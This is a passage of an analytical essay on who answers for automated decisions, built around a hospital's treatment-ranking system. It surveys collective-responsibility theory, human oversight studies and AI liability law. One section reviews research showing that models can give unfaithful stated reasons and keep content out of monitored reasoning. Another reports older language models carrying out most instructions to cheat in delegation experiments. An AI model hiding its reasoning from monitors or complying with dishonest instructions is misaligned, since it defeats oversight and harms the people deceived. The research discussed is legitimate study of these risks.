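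Pope Leo XIV (2026) made the objection in moral terms on 30 October, in an address to a meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that proposals to give them rights or legal personhood risk obscuring human responsibility and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". He also said that decisions affecting human life must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight. Such decisions seem to include who gets treatment.

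His warning fits the funding case better than the case of the ownerless agent. Someone harmed by an agent whose owner is dead already has only a faceless entity to confront, and a register backed by a fund would improve her position. In the funding case there are people to confront. If the ranking system were a legal person with its own complaints procedure, the director would have a new way to avoid a complainant, by referring her to that procedure.

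### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model could certainly write the patient a good letter. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer, and they have known for some years that it may not. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions, such as a suggested wrong answer or a new order for the options. The cues changed the models' answers, but the stated reasons did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed, as it should if the answer depends on the reasoning. They found that faithfulness varied between models and tasks.

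A model that had learned to give lower scores to diseases with little documentation might write to a patient that her treatment offers modest benefit, and she would have no way to tell this letter from an accurate one.

However, the authority could check the letter's explanation by rerunning the ranking with one fact changed. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes whichever fact the written reasoning presents as decisive. If the letter cites modest benefit as the reason for the disease's rank, but the rank doesn't change when engineers double the benefit, the letter gave the wrong reason. The paper also proposes using such checks in training, so that models learn to produce more faithful reasoning.

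Other recent findings are less encouraging. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and other researchers at OpenAI examined how well models can reason without writing and how much they can control their written reasoning. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some common training methods can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

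The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in December. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected. Models can now solve harder problems without written working, and they have become better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when told to.

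These studies are mostly about catching misbehavior, and they do not show that models usually misstate their reasons. The institute tested omission by giving models explicit instructions, and it has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. But the patient has cause to worry about instructions too, because the authority writes them and could tell the model to leave cost out of its letters if mentioning it was awkward. And if a model can reach a good verdict without writing out its reasoning, a good verdict is no evidence that the letter explains it. People also sometimes give reasons other than their real ones, so perfect faithfulness may be too much to ask, but a system that is supposed to answer for itself has to give explanations that are more than plausible.

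### What engineers can build and what others must decide

Models can already give reasons for their outputs. Making sure those are the reasons that actually led to the outputs is a technical problem. Counterfactual tests offer a way to work on it, although it has so far tended to get harder as models become more capable.

Getting a model to revise its ranking in response to reasons is only partly a technical problem. Engineers could send it one letter pointing out that no other treatment exists and another that is merely angry, and check that only the first affects the ranking. But somebody would first have to decide which objections should succeed, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the ranking. The authority would also have to give the model power over the money. Otherwise, a patient might successfully challenge her disease's low ranking and still go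 without treatment.

Legislators would have to grant an AI system a bank account, a place in a register and the standing to speak for a public body, because no improvement in the model would provide them. They would also have to decide whether a claim against the system comes on top of a claim against the authority or replaces it. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's output is not testimony until a person takes responsibility for it, so they would presumably say that the system's letters still needed a human signature. Whether a deposit and a registration number could ever replace that signature depends partly on what patients would accept as an answer.

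## Whether groups of people leave the same gap

A human signature helps the patient only if someone reached the decision and can defend it. The argument for human judgment rests on the assumption that such a person exists, which is reasonable when one official decides alone. But a panel of three used to make these decisions, and a group can reach a verdict that few or none of its members hold. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have worked out when this leaves nobody responsible.

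### A verdict that most of the panel opposed

Suppose the old panel funded a treatment only if it was both effective and fair to other patients, and its members voted on each criterion separately.

| Member | Effective? | Fair? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each criterion passes two to one, so the panel funds the treatment, although two of its three members think it should not. If this uses up the budget, the woman with the rare disease loses out to a treatment that most of the panel opposed.

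Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which generalizes a puzzle about courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives an example in which an appellant must get a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three would grant the retrial, but if they vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail and he is refused. The panel could refuse the patient in the same way if its rule were to fund any treatment that greatly lengthened life or had no alternative. Two members might each support her treatment on a different ground, and both grounds could still fail in separate votes.

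With three criteria, a group can reach a decision that every member opposes. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a committee that interviews a job candidate if majorities consider her a good researcher, a good teacher and likely to fulfil her administrative duties. Each of the three members doubts her on a different point, so all of them think the committee should not invite her, but every criterion passes two to one and she gets the interview. Philip Pettit concluded from a similar case that no individual is responsible for such a decision. The members would also have trouble answering for it. They could give three reasons, each with majority support, but none of them would believe all three.

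### Who could have prevented it

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) deny that the dilemma leaves a gap. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, if the person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and if the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A, B and C could each have voted no on both criteria, which would have made funding less likely, so all three are responsible.

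This assumes that panel members may vote against their real opinions. Pettit assumes they may not, which seems right for a panel that owes people an explanation. If B calls an effective treatment ineffective to get the result she wants, the record of her vote misstates her reasons. There would then be someone to blame for the outcome, but the panel's explanation to patients would be false.

Duijf and Van De Putte show that gaps can arise under some other rules even if members may vote insincerely. They also prove that no gap can arise if the rule is monotonic, meaning roughly that each criterion always counts in the same direction. The panel's rule is monotonic because being effective or fair never counts against a treatment.

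Computer scientists who study group decisions generally use a stricter test. It is based on the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing, which Harry Frankfurt formulated but also devised counterexamples to. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines an agent as counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. A responsibility gap exists if the outcome can occur with no agent responsible in this sense, and diffusion of responsibility exists if it can occur with two or more agents responsible.

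When the panel members vote simultaneously, none of them can be sure of stopping the treatment, because the other two can pass both criteria without her. So nobody is counterfactually responsible for funding it, not even A, who wanted it funded. If they vote aloud in the order A, B, C, fairness has one yes and one no when C's turn comes. C could then stop the treatment by voting no on fairness but honestly votes yes, so C alone is responsible for funding it.

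The test gives an even stranger result if A and B both vote yes on everything. C can no longer stop the treatment, and neither A nor B could have been sure of stopping it, so nobody is responsible for a decision that two people supported. Jiang and Naumov mention another kind of responsibility, "seeing to it", which applies to anyone whose action guarantees the outcome. B did that by casting the second yes on each criterion. So whether a group leaves a gap can depend on the definition of responsibility as much as on the group.

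### What it costs to close every gap

A better voting procedure can help, but only up to a point. Braham and van Hees call a procedure complete if somebody is always responsible for every feature of the outcome. It is uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for the same features; otherwise responsibility is fragmented. They prove that any procedure that is both complete and uniform has a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do.

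They illustrate fragmentation with an economics department choosing among Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favor of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped bring about the hiring of a social choice theorist but did what she could to avoid the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie helped bring about the hiring of a man but did what they could to avoid the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both features of the hire.

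The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, so it covers a choice among three treatments but not a yes-or-no vote on one. It assigns responsibility only to individuals, not to the committee as a body. It also treats any set of possible outcomes as a feature that somebody must be responsible for. Braham and van Hees admit that this is demanding, although their proof does not need every such set. The theorem shows only that a procedure without a dictator will produce a gap or fragmentation in some circumstances, which might be rare.

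Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid dictators and gaps. They reject dictators because concentrated power is dangerous, and gaps because culpable managers could escape blame after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Fragmentation makes it harder to compare how much each person owes, but the patient could accept that. She would still have two people to argue with if one member explained the panel's view of effectiveness and another its view of fairness.

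### Taking turns

Many institutions decide in stages, with each participant knowing what the earlier ones did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, give the example of a US bill that Congress passes and the President vetoes, after which Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so each can blame the other. They prove that when two agents take turns, the only way to rule out this diffusion of responsibility is to make one of them a dictator. With more agents, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the earlier moves select one agent who then chooses freely among all the options.

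Taking turns can also close a gap, because whoever moves last may be able to prevent the harm, but it does not always work. Jiang and Naumov's counterexample is a value judgment that people make without any machine. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and the board decides first. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later shows that he was innocent. By the counterfactual test, nobody is responsible for his death, because the board could not have guaranteed his survival when the governor might have refused too, and the governor could not overrule the board.

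Most people would still blame the board, and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to explain why. An agent has second-order responsibility for a harm if the agent could have prevented the gap by ensuring that someone would be responsible if the harm occurred. The board could have done this by supporting clemency, because the governor would then have been responsible for any execution. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for a gap in second-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, someone always has responsibility of order n or lower. In their example, a conference never reviews a paper because nobody assigned it a reviewer. The program chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is at fault.

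The hospital authority's director is in much the same position as the program chair. He replaced three people who could answer for refusals with a system that cannot, so he is responsible for the lack of an answer. This is a fair complaint against him, and it supports the claim that he should have kept the panel.

Some of this research treats having several responsible agents as an advantage. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine six factories and three lakes. Each factory in turn discharges waste into one of two neighboring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories use it. If one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, each can guarantee that all the fish survive. Each can therefore make up for the other's mistakes, and both are responsible if any fish die. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some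 division of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, then so does some division among exactly k agents. Their approach resembles Kiener's view that many people can be answerable at once.

The hospital authority could try something similar by letting either of two officials overturn any refusal. But its budget cannot cover every patient. Mohsen and Naumov count the death of fish in any lake as the harm, so that no factory can claim to have prevented it by sending its waste elsewhere. If the harm in the funding case is likewise that some patient goes without treatment, nobody can prevent it, and even the old panel was not counterfactually responsible for it. If the harm is only that this particular patient goes without treatment, an official can prevent it by taking the money from another patient. The test cannot be used to choose between these descriptions, because the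 right one depends on whose claim was stronger.

### Loops of people and machines

These models treat software as an agent like any other, so the ranking system could pass the counterfactual test if it could have ranked the disease higher. A procedure can therefore have no gap in Jiang and Naumov's sense and still have the one that worried Matthias. Jiang and Naumov say that, for now, responsibility for artificial agents' actions should probably fall to their owners and manufacturers.

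*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem about groups that contain both people and AI agents. It divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and sets out four axioms for them. Attributability allows a share only to agents whose actions affected the outcome. The Foreseeability Bound limits each agent's share to the probability of the outcome given that agent's action and information. Non-Vacuity requires at least one share to reach some minimum size, and Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1.

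The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another, as when a physician reviews a program's advice and the program adjusts to the physician's response. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops. They argue that nobody in a loop can foresee its joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can then total at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold they call the accountability horizon, this total is less than 1 and no division of responsibility can satisfy all the axioms.

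For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In one example, financial trading agents have a lowest score of 0.621, so the shares can total 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the score rises to 0.7, the shares can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. A hospital example, with physicians and three AI agents, has a score of only 0.175. Tibebu and Shemtaga made up these scores. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups check that the formulas agree with one another, not that they describe real organizations.

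A critic could reject Completeness, the axiom that shares of responsibility add up to 1, because responsibility need not be a fixed amount that people divide. On Kiener's account, each person can be answerable for all of a harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of the axiom, but that doctrine counts against it, because each defendant may be liable for the full loss.

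The Foreseeability Bound is even easier to reject. If a drunk driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on the way home and does so, the axiom caps his share of the responsibility at a thousandth. The cap also depends on what people know rather than what they should have found out, so a manager could reduce his share by never asking how the ranking treats rare diseases.

The proof also relies on a limit on foresight that leads to a contradiction. If only the members of a loop affect whether a market crashes, the limit should apply both to a crash and to no crash. With a score of 0.7, no member could give either outcome a probability above 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The same contradiction arises at every score above one half, which includes every case the theorem covers. So the limit cannot hold in general, and the threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga derive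 from it is unproved.

Even a sound version of the theorem would not apply to the patient's complaint. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt arrangements in which people review an AI system's output and the system does not react to them during the decision. The authority's ranking works this way within any one year, so the theorem does not limit its autonomy.

### Reasons and apologies

Human institutions also leave gaps, so defenders of human judgment have to argue that the machine's gap is larger or worse. *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (Collins, 2018) separates causal, moral and prospective responsibility, and asks which kinds of group can bear each. The panel and the ranking system leave different gaps. After a discursive dilemma, it may be hard to say who is to blame for the panel's decision, but each member can give reasons for her own votes. Nobody can give the reasons for the ranking system's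 verdicts, although it is easy to say who installed it.

The panel probably also leaves a gap less often than the ranking does. The panel's gap appears only when the votes fall in certain patterns, and members who compare their conclusions will notice it. The ranking leaves the patient's question unanswered every time it leads to a refusal. But this advantage depends on how the panel works. If its members scored treatments on anonymous forms and a clerk added up the scores, a refused patient might learn no more from the panel than from the machine.

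When people hold a group responsible, they also consider more than who could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* reports laboratory experiments in which groups with weighted votes divided money and the recipients could punish individual members. Recipients punished unfair divisions, mainly targeting the member who had the power to make proposals and the one with the most votes. The evidence that they targeted members with a veto was only weak. In the funding case, the ranking system makes the proposals, so the patient may direct her anger at a system that cannot reply.

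The formal models assign responsibility for an outcome but leave out what people say to each other afterwards. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. They guess differently, and neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither could have made it less likely. The friends would still apologize, explain why they went where they did, and choose a place for next time. Similarly, a panel that had funded a treatment most of its members opposed could tell the patient who lost out how the votes fell, apologize to her, and vote again.

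## Whether keeping a human decider keeps anyone answerable

As a compromise between the panel and the machine, the hospital authority could keep the machine's ranking and have an official approve each refusal before the letter goes out. The patient would then have a named person to argue with. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds this arrangement throughout current American plans for AI in government, but doubts the assumption behind it that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability. Defenders of human judgment make a similar assumption when they argue that people should make value judgments because people can answer for them. Their argument therefore depends on whether people can still answer for judgments they make with these systems.

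### Asking a machine to cheat

People may behave worse when they hand a task over than when they do it themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that bear on this. In the first, 597 participants earned one cent for every point reported across ten die rolls, and nothing stopped them from inflating the results. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways: writing a rule for what to report for each number, picking a set of sample reports for the machine to learn from, or turning a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

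About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, about half among those who picked training data, and about 15% among those who turned the dial. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that training data and dials let them get the money without spelling out the lie. This explanation fits the rule writers less well, because they did have to spell it out, and the researchers had not expected their honesty to fall.

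The hospital authority also instructed its system with examples. A director who wanted to save money could have picked training data from the years when the panel was strictest. He would not have had to write down that people with rare diseases should go without. If the patient asked who decided that, he could truthfully say that he gave no such instruction. The stakes in the experiment were a few cents, and no participant had to face a sick person afterwards. But being answerable requires reasons that someone can state, and participants used the vaguer controls to avoid stating theirs.

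Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human agents. Participants reported that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often. A further study used a tax game in which people earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended human agents to declare.

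The agents themselves differed much more. In the die game, 975 other people received the instructions and could earn money by following them. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models would do. Adding an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating to the instructions reduced compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

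A person who has to instruct a machine and a subordinate in the same words seems to be about as honest with either. But the subordinate may refuse. If the director told a civil servant to hold back patients with rare diseases, she could object, ask for the instruction in writing or go to a newspaper, and he would then have to explain himself. If a system simply complies, he has one fewer occasion when he must give reasons. He might also choose the system because it complies. In a supplementary study, people who picked an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

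### Whom people punish

Delegating a decision can also change how others treat the person who delegates it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put Swiss students into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three francs. Player A could give everyone five points, or take nine, give nine to player B and leave one each for the two recipients. A could also pass the choice to B. One of the recipients, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

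When A chose the unfair split directly, recipients punished A by taking an average of 4.27 points. When A passed the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The A players seem to have anticipated this, since only 17% delegated when recipients could not punish, compared with 56% when they could. In a version with ten rounds, recipients kept sparing the player who delegated even as they gained experience, and A players delegated in 53% of cases in the first half and 66% in the second.

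Another version replaced B's choice with a computerized die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Bs had picked it equally often in the original game, but participants did not know that. Recipients took 4.64 points from an A who chose the unfair split and 2.98 from an A whose die picked it. Using the die therefore removed about a third of the penalty, whereas passing the choice to a person had removed about two-thirds. Fewer As used the die (39%) than had used B (56%), but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

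A die is a poor analogy for a ranking system because nobody thinks a die weighs reasons. Patients might treat a learning system more like an expert. Oimann and Tollon mention studies in which people are willing to blame robots, which suggests that such a system could draw more blame away from the director than a die would. If so, the patient would be angry at the machine, and the director would be more comfortable than he should be.

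Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility, which predicted the punishments better than theories based on a dislike of inequality or a wish to repay unkindness. It divides responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Based on players' actual choices in the main game, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved, 40% after A delegated and 100% after B chose unfairly. A's move accounts for about one percentage point of the rise and B's for about 60, so B bears nearly all the responsibility. The measure assigns none to chance, so if A raises the probability by delegating to a die, A bears all the responsibility for an unfair result.

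If the ranking system is counted as chance and it refuses more people unfairly than the panel did, the measure makes the director wholly responsible for those refusals. If it refuses fewer, nobody is responsible for any of them. That may be a reasonable way to assign penalties, but the patient still has a claim to an explanation even if the director reduced unfair refusals overall, and a measure built to predict punishment doesn't account for that claim.

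### Blame that lands on the wrong person

Punishment in a laboratory shows whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves it. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, changed the game so that an intermediary could only choose between two unfair splits. When the first player delegated, recipients still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose an unfair split directly. Punishment did not shift in this way when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Having a choice was apparently enough to attract blame, even when every option was unfair.

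The official who approves refusals would be in much the same position. Once the authority has set the budget, she can fund one patient only by refusing another. A patient she refuses might well be angrier with her than with the people who set the budget and bought the system.

An official who knows only that the treatment ranked too low can offer little except regret, and she might also make things worse by writing a kind letter. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about an unfair division. Recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the news and there was room to shift blame. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers explained why the division was necessary. Garofalo and Rott conclude that recipients took the regret for an attempt to shift blame.

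Blame can also fall on people higher up. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* describes residents who take complaints about automated decisions to elected politicians, although other people had already set the system's priorities when they designed and authorized it. The politicians may deserve some of the blame if they approved the system or failed to ask about it. That depends on what they did and what they could have known, which the number of complaints they receive doesn't show.

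The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the way responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. In the comparison as quoted by EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry, the operator takes the force and the technological system is protected. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. One was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments were giving unreliable readings.

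Elish chose her accidents because they illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Limited control also does not make a person blameless. A pilot who responds badly to an emergency he did not create may deserve part of the blame. But it is unjust to give him the share that belongs to the people who designed the controls or decided how much he would practice flying by hand.

### Sixteen people who explain the machine's decisions

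Crashes are rare, but the hospital official's difficulty would arise on an ordinary working day. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had regularly used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors and five worked in banks. The other five ranged from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director, and their systems assigned shifts, allocated resources or made recommendations. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

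The doctors still made the final decision. A radiologist described the AI as being in the background, "trying to find its way in how to best assist us". The bank workers had lost that authority. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and the workers passed the result on to the customer. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". They call the mismatch between what such workers answer for and what they decide an "accountability-authority asymmetry".

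A loan officer told the interviewers about two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could not explain the difference and ended up saying he was sorry. Two branch managers had seen refusals that seemed to overlook the cause of a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. They had relevant information that the system lacked, but few ways to add it or change the result, so they could listen to a customer's good objection but do almost nothing about it.

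The bank workers wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. In a design exercise after the interviews, they came up with explanations of this kind for customers. Such explanations would help a borrower, who can pay off a credit card and apply again. They would help the patient less, because she cannot change the fact that her disease is rare and has only one treatment. She needs someone to consider whether those facts should have counted against her.

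Unlike the bank workers, the recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation. But he then had to justify himself to his team, while agreeing with the system required no defense. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An organization that works this way collects reasons for the exceptions but not for most of its decisions. If the hospital authority did the same, the official would have reasons on file for the patients she rescued by overriding the system, but none to give the others.

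Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people, and the arrangements match the sectors almost exactly, so we cannot separate the effect of losing authority from the effect of working in a bank. They did not interview the customers, who might have wanted either more explanation or less than the workers thought they needed. A larger field study had similar findings, though. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that companies expected employees to defend AI decisions they had not made. When employees could no longer learn from the people to whom they explained decisions, the duty to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI's answer.

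### Naming someone

Management advice on AI agents tends to favor naming a responsible person. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, of the 29 who replied, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed to some degree. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would treat agents as autonomous in some settings but not for high-stakes decisions.

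The vote records what these experts expect, so it cannot show that such governance fails. People could also agree with the statement for different reasons, either because an agent might make bad decisions or only because it might be unsuitable to hold responsible. The accompanying recommendations are more useful here. One was to name a human accountable for every decision, and another was to govern the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility is shared.

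An organization can do both, but the first takes much less time and money. The hospital authority could put the official's name on the refusal letters within a week. Giving her access to the engineers, a say in the training data and enough money to act on a successful objection would take months and need the director's agreement. If the authority only added her name, it would have created a crumple zone. More organizations may soon face this choice. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites an international study in which 10% of organizations said they had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected the figure to reach 35% within three years.

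### When the reviewer does have the power

Giving the official real authority over the ranking would address the bank workers' complaint, but it might not make her answerable for the results, because people often use such authority badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can do the overseeing, which nobody had tested.

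People who use a machine's advice to make decisions can make two kinds of error. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow the advice with too little independent checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The other is overriding the machine when it was right. People are often bad at telling good advice from bad, so asking them to defer less can reduce the first error but increase the second. Their overrides can also bring back prejudices that the algorithm was supposed to keep out.

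Some of the policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand it, and avoid relying on it too heavily. Green objects that writing these requirements into a policy does not ensure that reviewers meet them. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably help people catch its mistakes either, since a plausible explanation can also make bad advice easier to accept.

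Green's second criticism is that the rules do harm even where the reviewers change nothing. The rules make a questionable algorithm look safe, which encourages agencies to adopt it, and they let the agency and its supplier blame someone else when it fails. This resembles the agency laundering that Rubel, Castro and Pham described, in which a technology obscures who is responsible, except that here the responsibility falls on an employee.

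His alternative is to require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. In the funding case, the director would have to explain much better why the authority uses a ranking. That would not by itself tell the patient why her disease ranked where it did. But an agency that had to produce evidence might discover that nobody could oversee the ranking, and keep the panel.

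A defender of human judgment can accept all this, because Green's evidence concerns people who review a machine's output. Under the argument set out earlier, people would make the value judgments themselves and machines would do only descriptive work. This distinction helps the defender's case, but an official who receives an exact estimate of benefit and cost for every treatment may still find it hard to depart from the ranking those estimates imply. Oregon's commissioners were able to do so because the computed list was obviously absurd, with crooked teeth above serious illnesses, but they might have missed or accepted a subtler mistake.

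### What it takes to answer in substance

An official can answer for a refusal if she had time to consider it, knew the relevant facts, could have decided otherwise, and decided for her own reasons. A system can satisfy some of these conditions while preventing others. The bank workers had plenty of contact with customers but lacked information and power. The recruiting director had the power, but using it had drawbacks. Of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed, the doctors came closest to meeting all four conditions, because checking the machine was already part of their job.

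Time is the easiest condition to measure and probably the first that organizations give up. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, a University of Michigan notice, quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The official also needs more information than the machine's output, because if she sees only a rank and a short justification, she cannot notice that the file on a rare disease was thin. Her power must extend to the money, and using that power must not leave her worse off than agreeing with the machine, or she will learn to agree.

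The condition about reasons is harder to check, because a person can sincerely believe that she agrees with a verdict she would never have reached alone. A simple test would be to have her write down her own decision and reasons before she sees the machine's decision. The authority could then count how often she changes her mind, and in which direction. Her signature adds little if she abandons her own view nearly every time the two conflict, but it provides some accountability if she sometimes keeps her view and can say what the machine missed.

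This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine gets better. Suppose a task has a checkable yes-or-no answer, the system is right 98% of the time, a human reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 116 times, and if the reviewer always insists on her own answer, she will correct 18 mistakes and introduce 98. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about, the responsible thing is to defer, and then she can't honestly give reasons of her own for the decision, only that the system is usually right.

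Nobody can give an accuracy rate, such as 98%, for value judgments. The official therefore has less reason to defer to the system's ranking than a radiologist has to defer to a program with a good record of finding tumors. In practice she may defer just as readily, because the same system forecasts costs and survival very well and presents its priorities in the same format. She would have to remember in every case that accurate forecasts are no evidence that the priorities are right.

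A person reviewing a stronger system could meet all four conditions in some cases, but seldom across a whole caseload. Suppose the ranking leaves 1,000 treatments unfunded each year, and an official needs a day to study one, form a view and compare it with the machine's. In 200 working days she could answer for a fifth of the refusals. The authority would need five officials to cover them all, two more people than the panel had.

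## How the law assigns responsibility for automated decisions

Several critics of the responsibility gap suggest that responsibility can simply be assigned. If so, legislatures should be able to assign it, and they have tried in two ways. Some laws make people and companies liable for what a machine did, however independently it acted. Others require a person to make the decision, or at least to be able to step in.

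### "The AI did it"

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused his claim because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill then before the state senate, cites the case as an attempt at a defense that no defendant had yet used successfully.

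California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants from arguing that AI caused a harm autonomously. The provision it created, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff. A legislative committee justified the bill as preserving the principle that humans are responsible for the harms they cause, however autonomous their tools. It also expected the risk of liability to make companies more careful. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, makes the same case.

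California's statute lets a computer make decisions and holds someone else liable for them. The law firm Baker Botts presents the statute as a corollary of IBM's 1979 line that computers cannot be accountable. The firm reasons that the people and organizations behind them will have to answer instead. IBM, however, concluded that a computer must never make a management decision.

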